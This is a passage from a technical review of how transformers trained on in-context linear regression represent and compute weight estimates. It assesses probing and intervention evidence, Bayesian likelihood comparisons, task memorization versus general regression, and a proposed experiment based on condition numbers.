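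Transplants worked best from the second of the three layers and became less effective in deeper models, with results close to guessing at eight layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper models may approximate the least-squares solution directly and rely less on a stored encoding. They made the transplant work in eight-layer models by adding it to the training objective, but only in a middle or late layer. Ordinary training evidently doesn't require the network to gather everything about w in one place, so a probe-guided edit on a deep regression transformer could fail at every single token even if the network uses w.

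A transplant could succeed even if the hidden state doesn't contain weights. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that such a state works as a single artificial example, formed by adding up the prompt's examples with fixed coefficients. They prove that training a linear-attention transformer on regression has solutions of this kind when each prompt has an extra token between the input and its label. If the coefficients are 1, 1 and 1, the running prompt gives the artificial input (2, 3) and label 1, which is consistent with w = (2, −1) because 2·2 − 3 = 1. The network would then predict by doing regression on this one example.

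One noiseless example fixes only one component of w, so it would leave most of the error in six dimensions. The result from Yang and colleagues is too accurate for the transplant to have acted as a single example, and they also found that transplants worked only when there was no extra token between input and label. The distinction still matters for interpreting interventions, because transplanting an artificial example changes the output as if w had changed, but only along one direction of x. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the network gives correct answers after the transplant for inputs in all directions.

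In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) edited hidden states that reflected which coordinates of w were active, which is more specific than a whole task but less specific than w itself. Their weight vectors had 16 coordinates, only four of them active, and there were four possible sets of active coordinates. In a 12-layer transformer, the hidden states at the fifth layer formed a separate cluster for each set. The error rose sharply when the researchers replaced the states for one set with the average state for another, and fell when they used the average for the correct set.

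This suggests that the later layers use the fifth layer's states to determine which coordinates are active. The average state over many prompts with different weights can't contain any particular w, so the network must still get the values of the four active weights from the examples. At an earlier stage of training, three of the four sets shared one cluster, and swapping averages between those three had little effect. This makes general damage to the hidden states a less likely explanation for a rise in error.

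## What successful decoding shows about the algorithm

Researchers who infer an algorithm from a probe usually argue that a network runs algorithm A because A computes a quantity I and a probe decodes I from the hidden states. The conclusion doesn't follow, because other algorithms may compute I too. For example, Newton's iteration passes through some of the same iterates as gradient descent, so researchers should expect a probe to decode gradient-descent iterates from a network that runs Newton's iteration. Failing to decode I doesn't refute A either, since a network can run A without writing I into a hidden state. Linear attention, for instance, can run gradient descent without writing the weights into a hidden state.

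### Comparing likelihoods

The argument works better as a comparison. The question is how much more probable the successful decoding would be if the network ran A than if it ran something else. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | decoded) = P(decoded | A) P(A) / [P(decoded | A) P(A) + P(decoded | rivals) P(rivals)].

Suppose that algorithm A has a prior probability of 0.5, and that a probe is 95% likely to decode I if the model uses A and 80% likely if it uses a rival algorithm. A successful probe raises the probability of A only to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.40), or 0.54, however high the R^2. A failed probe would have been more informative, lowering the probability to 0.2.

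Good controls make successful decoding stronger evidence for A because they make it less likely under the rival hypotheses. If a partial R^2 or a well-chosen control model cut that chance from 80% to 20%, the same success would raise the probability of A to 83%. The same calculation applies to an intervention, which is usually stronger evidence because fewer rival hypotheses predict its result.

Probes on one network are rarely independent, so adding more of them helps less than it seems to. With long prompts, for instance, a network that holds only w will also pass a probe for the moment vector. If five probes were independent, and each succeeded 95% of the time when the network uses the proposed algorithm and 80% of the time when it doesn't, five successes would raise the probability that it uses the algorithm from 0.5 to 0.70.

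The alternative algorithms also have to include ones that nobody has written down yet. Much of the debate has been between gradient descent and faster iterative methods, but the network in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) appears to use the closed formula without iterating. It was trained to predict the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters that pushes many of them to zero. Both choices favour a compact closed-form solution, so the result provides little evidence about how likely an ordinary transformer is to learn one.

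A construction also doesn't settle the prior probability that a trained model uses the algorithm. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* distinguishes whether an architecture can express an algorithm from whether training can find it, and a construction shows only that the architecture can express it.

### Why the weights are a weak discriminator

Accurate regression methods have to agree on a great deal. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the log-likelihood of a candidate weight vector v is, up to a constant,

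−(y^T y − 2 v · X^T y + v^T X^T X v) / (2σ²).

The term y^T y is the same for every v, so X^T X and X^T y contain all the information in the prompt about w, which makes them sufficient statistics. In 20 dimensions they have 230 distinct entries, regardless of the number of examples.

If the prior on w is also Gaussian, the best prediction at any new input is the dot product of that input with the ridge weights. Any model that predicts nearly as well must therefore make nearly the same predictions as those weights. If the inputs are standard normal and the model's average squared error exceeds the best possible by ε, then ε is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the ridge predictions. Replacing the model's predictions with their best linear fit cannot widen that gap, so the average squared distance between the weights of that fit and the ridge weights is at most ε.

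The transformer from Garg and colleagues had a squared error of 0.0006 per dimension after 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, or 0.012 in total. The squared length of the true weight vector w averages 20, so the model's implied weights must predict w with an R^2 of at least 0.9994. The same is true of any model with that error, whatever algorithm it uses.

This guarantee covers the outputs, and whether it extends to the hidden states depends on the architecture. A recurrent network reads the prompt one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed-size state. After the last example, that state must determine the network's answer at every possible new input, so it also determines the implied weights. A sufficiently flexible probe would decode the weights from any accurate recurrent network, so its success would not be evidence for one algorithm over another.

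At each new x-token, a causal transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens and compute a prediction for that one input, so it doesn't need to compute a weight vector beforehand. Decoding accurate weights from a single y-token therefore shows that the network combined the examples before the new input arrived. This is evidence against methods that start from the new input, such as preconditioning it and then using the labels, but it doesn't distinguish between methods that all end with a weight vector.

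Successful decoding is moderate evidence even against methods that start from the new input. The network has to predict the label of every later input in the prompt, so storing an estimate of the weight vector would save repeated work. It could also store one while computing part of its answer another way.

### Recognizing a task instead of solving it

The likelihood formula holds for any prior on w, so it also covers a network that doesn't solve a regression problem. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained such networks on prompts whose weight vectors all came from a pool of M vectors drawn before training, with new inputs and noise in each prompt. The problems had eight dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, and the main model had eight layers.

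The best predictor for this training data uses a weighted average of the vectors in the pool, with weights proportional to exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is a vector's summed squared error on the prompt's examples. Suppose the pool contains only (2, −1) and (1, 1), and the prompt so far contains only the first running example, with input (1, 0) and label 2. The two vectors have squared errors of 0 and 1, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the estimate is (1.88, −0.76). Ridge regression with the Bayes penalty gives (1.6, 0), because the example contains no information about the second coordinate. The pool method's value of −0.76 for that coordinate comes from the vectors memorized in training.

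After all three running examples, the pool estimate is almost exactly (2, −1), so a probe would decode w from a network that held this estimate. The network might also compute the moment vector X^T y before it computes the estimate, since the fit of each pool vector v depends on v · X^T y − ½ v^T X^T X v. A probing study could therefore find the moment vector in the middle layers and the weights in later ones, the order Akyürek and colleagues reported, even if the network only recognizes weight vectors it has seen before.

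Prompts with new weight vectors help distinguish the pool method from ridge regression. Transformers trained on up to about 64 vectors matched the pool method on those vectors but did much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the pool grew, the transformers approached ridge regression faster than the pool method did. Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformers more training prompts without enlarging the pool. The extra data made the transformers more like the pool method when the pool was below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, and more like ridge regression when it was above.

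The threshold was about 2,900 vectors for a smaller, four-layer model. Adding layers or widening the hidden states raised it, and weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, lowered it. These results are consistent with the network memorizing the pool when it has enough capacity.

Above the threshold, the transformers didn't learn the pool method, even though it would still have had a lower training loss. This is better evidence for a general regression procedure than a decoded weight vector would be. It also means that a trained transformer doesn't necessarily make the Bayes-optimal predictions for its training data.

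Testing on new weight vectors is less demanding when the pool of training vectors is large. In eight dimensions, the closest of 64 random vectors is typically at a squared distance of about 4 from a new one, compared with 8 for guessing zero. With 32,768 vectors, the distance falls to about 0.8, so a network that only looked up the closest training vector could reach an R^2 of around 0.9 on new weights. Lookup can't explain the result from Garg and colleagues, whose transformer was far more accurate than the best match among its training vectors. Probing studies of regression transformers should still report how many weight vectors the model was trained on.

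Other kinds of diversity matter besides the number of tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of diversity for linear functions and also found a transition from a specialized solution to a general one.

### Training on half the input space

Hill and colleagues take poor generalization as evidence that their transformer doesn't implement any regression algorithm. The model had 12 layers, eight attention heads and 256-dimensional hidden states, and in the main experiment it failed on inputs outside the ten-dimensional subspace it had trained on.

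One possible defence is that the network runs least squares on only the part of each input inside the training subspace. Researchers tested this by blending components from inside and outside that subspace in varying proportions. They compared the transformer with least squares on inputs projected onto the subspace, keeping the original labels. The transformer's error grew steadily as the outside share increased, and its performance didn't match that of least squares on the projected inputs.

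However, even a network that ran least squares perfectly inside the subspace would probably not match least squares on inputs with components outside it. The gradient for the input embedding matrix is the product of an error signal and the input, so after a short warm-up, training stopped changing how that matrix treats the other ten directions. Components in those directions therefore enter the network as interference that it never learned to ignore.

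The version with restricted weights avoids this problem because the inputs cover all 20 dimensions, and its results look like Bayesian prediction with a learned prior. When Hill and colleagues trained models on weights from subspaces of five, ten and 15 dimensions, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace, as it should for a model that has learned the subspace. The implied weights of the ten-dimensional model had an average length of 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. Both lengths are puzzlingly small, since a weight vector from the training distribution has a length of about 3, so the contrast between them is more useful than the values.

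Two further experiments in the paper changed the noise and the input scale. A transformer trained on noisy labels and tested on clean ones did about as well as ridge regression and worse than least squares. Hill and colleagues correctly count this as dependence on the training data, but a ridge solver with its penalty fixed during training would have the same dependence.

In the scaling experiment, all the inputs were multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 10. Least squares was unaffected, while the transformer's error grew rapidly. This rules out an exact solver that works at any scale, but not gradient descent with a fixed step size, which would also fail on larger inputs. With 40 standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues of X^T X lie roughly between 3.4 and 117, and the best fixed step size is 1/60. Multiplying the inputs by 1.5 raises the largest eigenvalue to 262. Each step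 multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 262/60, or about −3.4, so after six steps the error is about 1,500 times larger.

The same failure can occur when the learned rule is known. The single layer of linear attention in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* learns something close to one gradient step, yet fails when the covariance of the inputs changes. Whether the failure happens can also depend on the training data. Hill and colleagues found that training on inputs scaled by 1, 2 and 3 greatly reduced the damage from scaling. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* proves that if the weights of the training tasks come from a union of subspaces, a single layer of linear attention can generalize across all angles between the subspaces, including to regions that had zero probability in training.

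Even on familiar prompts, the transformer's error levelled off well above that of least squares. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found a similar floor, at a squared error of about 10^-5, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. They also found that transformers trained on basic linear algebra operations had difficulty learning even element-wise multiplication precisely. Inaccurate multiplication would limit the precision of any algorithm the network ran, so the error floor is weak evidence about which algorithm it runs.

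Hill and colleagues attribute the failures to the geometry of the final hidden states. On familiar prompts, two fixed directions accounted for 98.5% of the length of these states. Removing everything else changed the predictions by a mean squared error of 0.195, which is small compared with the label variance of about 10. But the last hidden state only has to provide one number, the predicted label, so it's unsurprising that few directions dominate it, and this could happen with any regression algorithm.

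The pattern is more useful as a warning sign. In a test designed to pass 95% of familiar prompts, 94% passed, compared with 19% of prompts from the perpendicular subspace. The pattern's correlation with the loss was −0.56, which corresponds to about 31% of the variance. This correlation was calculated across familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

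### How far the mesa-optimization evidence goes

Von Oswald and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from their probes than Akyürek and colleagues draw from theirs. After finding that the next state and the preconditioned input became easier to decode in deeper layers, they write that training "has therefore discovered a hybrid algorithm".

The researchers support this with more than decoding, including control networks trained on a single fixed matrix. They also considered a rival explanation that makes different predictions, in which the network finds the earlier states most similar to the current one and averages the states that followed them, roughly as attention circuits called induction heads do. When the researchers increased the dimension and the sequence length in proportion, this method became less accurate, while the accuracy of least squares barely changed. The method also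 needs attention that selects a few close matches, which doesn't fit with how little performance the networks lost when linear attention replaced a layer after the first.

Some of their other evidence is less useful. They argued that if transformers solve least squares gradually, adding an attention layer that solves it exactly should improve them. The layer did improve them, and a network with one softmax layer followed by this layer outperformed every other model they tried. But an exact solver should help almost any network on a task where least squares is close to optimal, whatever the network was computing before.

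More cautious researchers, including Akyürek and colleagues, treat decoding as preliminary evidence. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* says it is still unclear whether claims about learned algorithms in simplified settings carry over to standard transformers trained end to end. In *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, the writer had expected a paper on gradient descent in the forward pass to explain how GPT learns from a few examples, but found that it was about regression problems.

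What successful decoding shows about the algorithm depends on the network. For one layer of linear attention, the trained parameters nearly match the construction, so there is little doubt that the layer performs a gradient step. For the deeper networks from von Oswald and colleagues, the evidence for some iterative regression method is good, but the evidence for the particular hybrid they propose is weaker because it rests largely on two probes succeeding together. For an ordinary softmax transformer trained on regression prompts, a decoded weight vector is only a reason to run further tests.

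### An experiment that could separate the candidates

A better experiment would focus on where the candidates' predictions differ. The clearest difference is how the number of steps grows with the condition number of X^T X. The table gives the number of steps each method needs, with its best fixed settings, to reduce the error to 10% of its starting value in every direction.

| Method | Condition number 4 | Condition number 16 | Condition number 64 |
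|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 19 | 74 |
| Chebyshev iteration | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Newton's iteration | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each time the condition number quadruples, gradient descent needs about four times as many steps, Chebyshev iteration needs about twice as many, Newton's iteration needs about two more, and a closed formula needs no more. These growth rates hold for any number of steps per layer, provided every layer does the same number. An error of 10% is far above the transformers' precision floor.

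The transformer should train on prompts with all these condition numbers, so that a failure isn't just due to unfamiliar inputs. The largest eigenvalue should stay the same, because otherwise a fixed step size could overshoot. The low-variance directions should change randomly from prompt to prompt.

This last precaution is needed because measuring the error at each layer requires a probe. Fu and colleagues trained a new output layer for every layer of the transformer to see how the predictions improved with depth. Such a readout measures the best prediction a linear map can extract, which may be better than anything the network has computed by that layer. If the weak directions were always the same, the readout could learn to correct for them.

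Prompts with fewer examples than dimensions would test whether a network has memorized tasks. Gradient descent from zero, Newton's iteration and ridge regression all produce estimates that are linear combinations of the prompt's inputs, so those estimates have no component perpendicular to the inputs. If a network instead retrieves a weight vector from its training pool, its estimate will usually have such a component, like the −0.76 in the earlier example. Researchers can measure this component in the implied weights and then check whether a probe also finds it.

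Researchers should write down their predictions before fitting any probe. A 12-layer transformer with 80 tokens has 960 hidden states, so if they try enough targets, some probe will probably succeed somewhere, and it is then easy to find a construction that fits the result. Von Oswald and colleagues settled on their hybrid after seeing the probe results. Their earlier work on GD++ made the hybrid plausible, but it still needs a separate test.

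For each candidate algorithm, researchers should write down the predicted growth rate, the order in which quantities appear, the effect of an intervention and a probability for each outcome. Suppose they expect the number of layers to grow by a factor of less than 1.7 between condition numbers 16 and 64 with probability 0.9 under Newton's iteration and 0.1 under the slower methods. If they observe this, the probability of Newton's iteration relative to the slower methods rises from 0.5 to 0.9. They should also leave some probability for the results matching no candidate.

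A transformer trained on varied condition numbers may learn a different algorithm from one trained on standard normal inputs, so the result might not apply to the models in earlier studies. Researchers can test those models directly, because the condition number already varies across ordinary prompts. In 20 dimensions, it is typically about 34 after 40 standard normal inputs, about 100 after 30 and about 320 after 25. All these prompt lengths occur in ordinary training, so grouping prompts by condition number would give a similar comparison without unfamiliar inputs.
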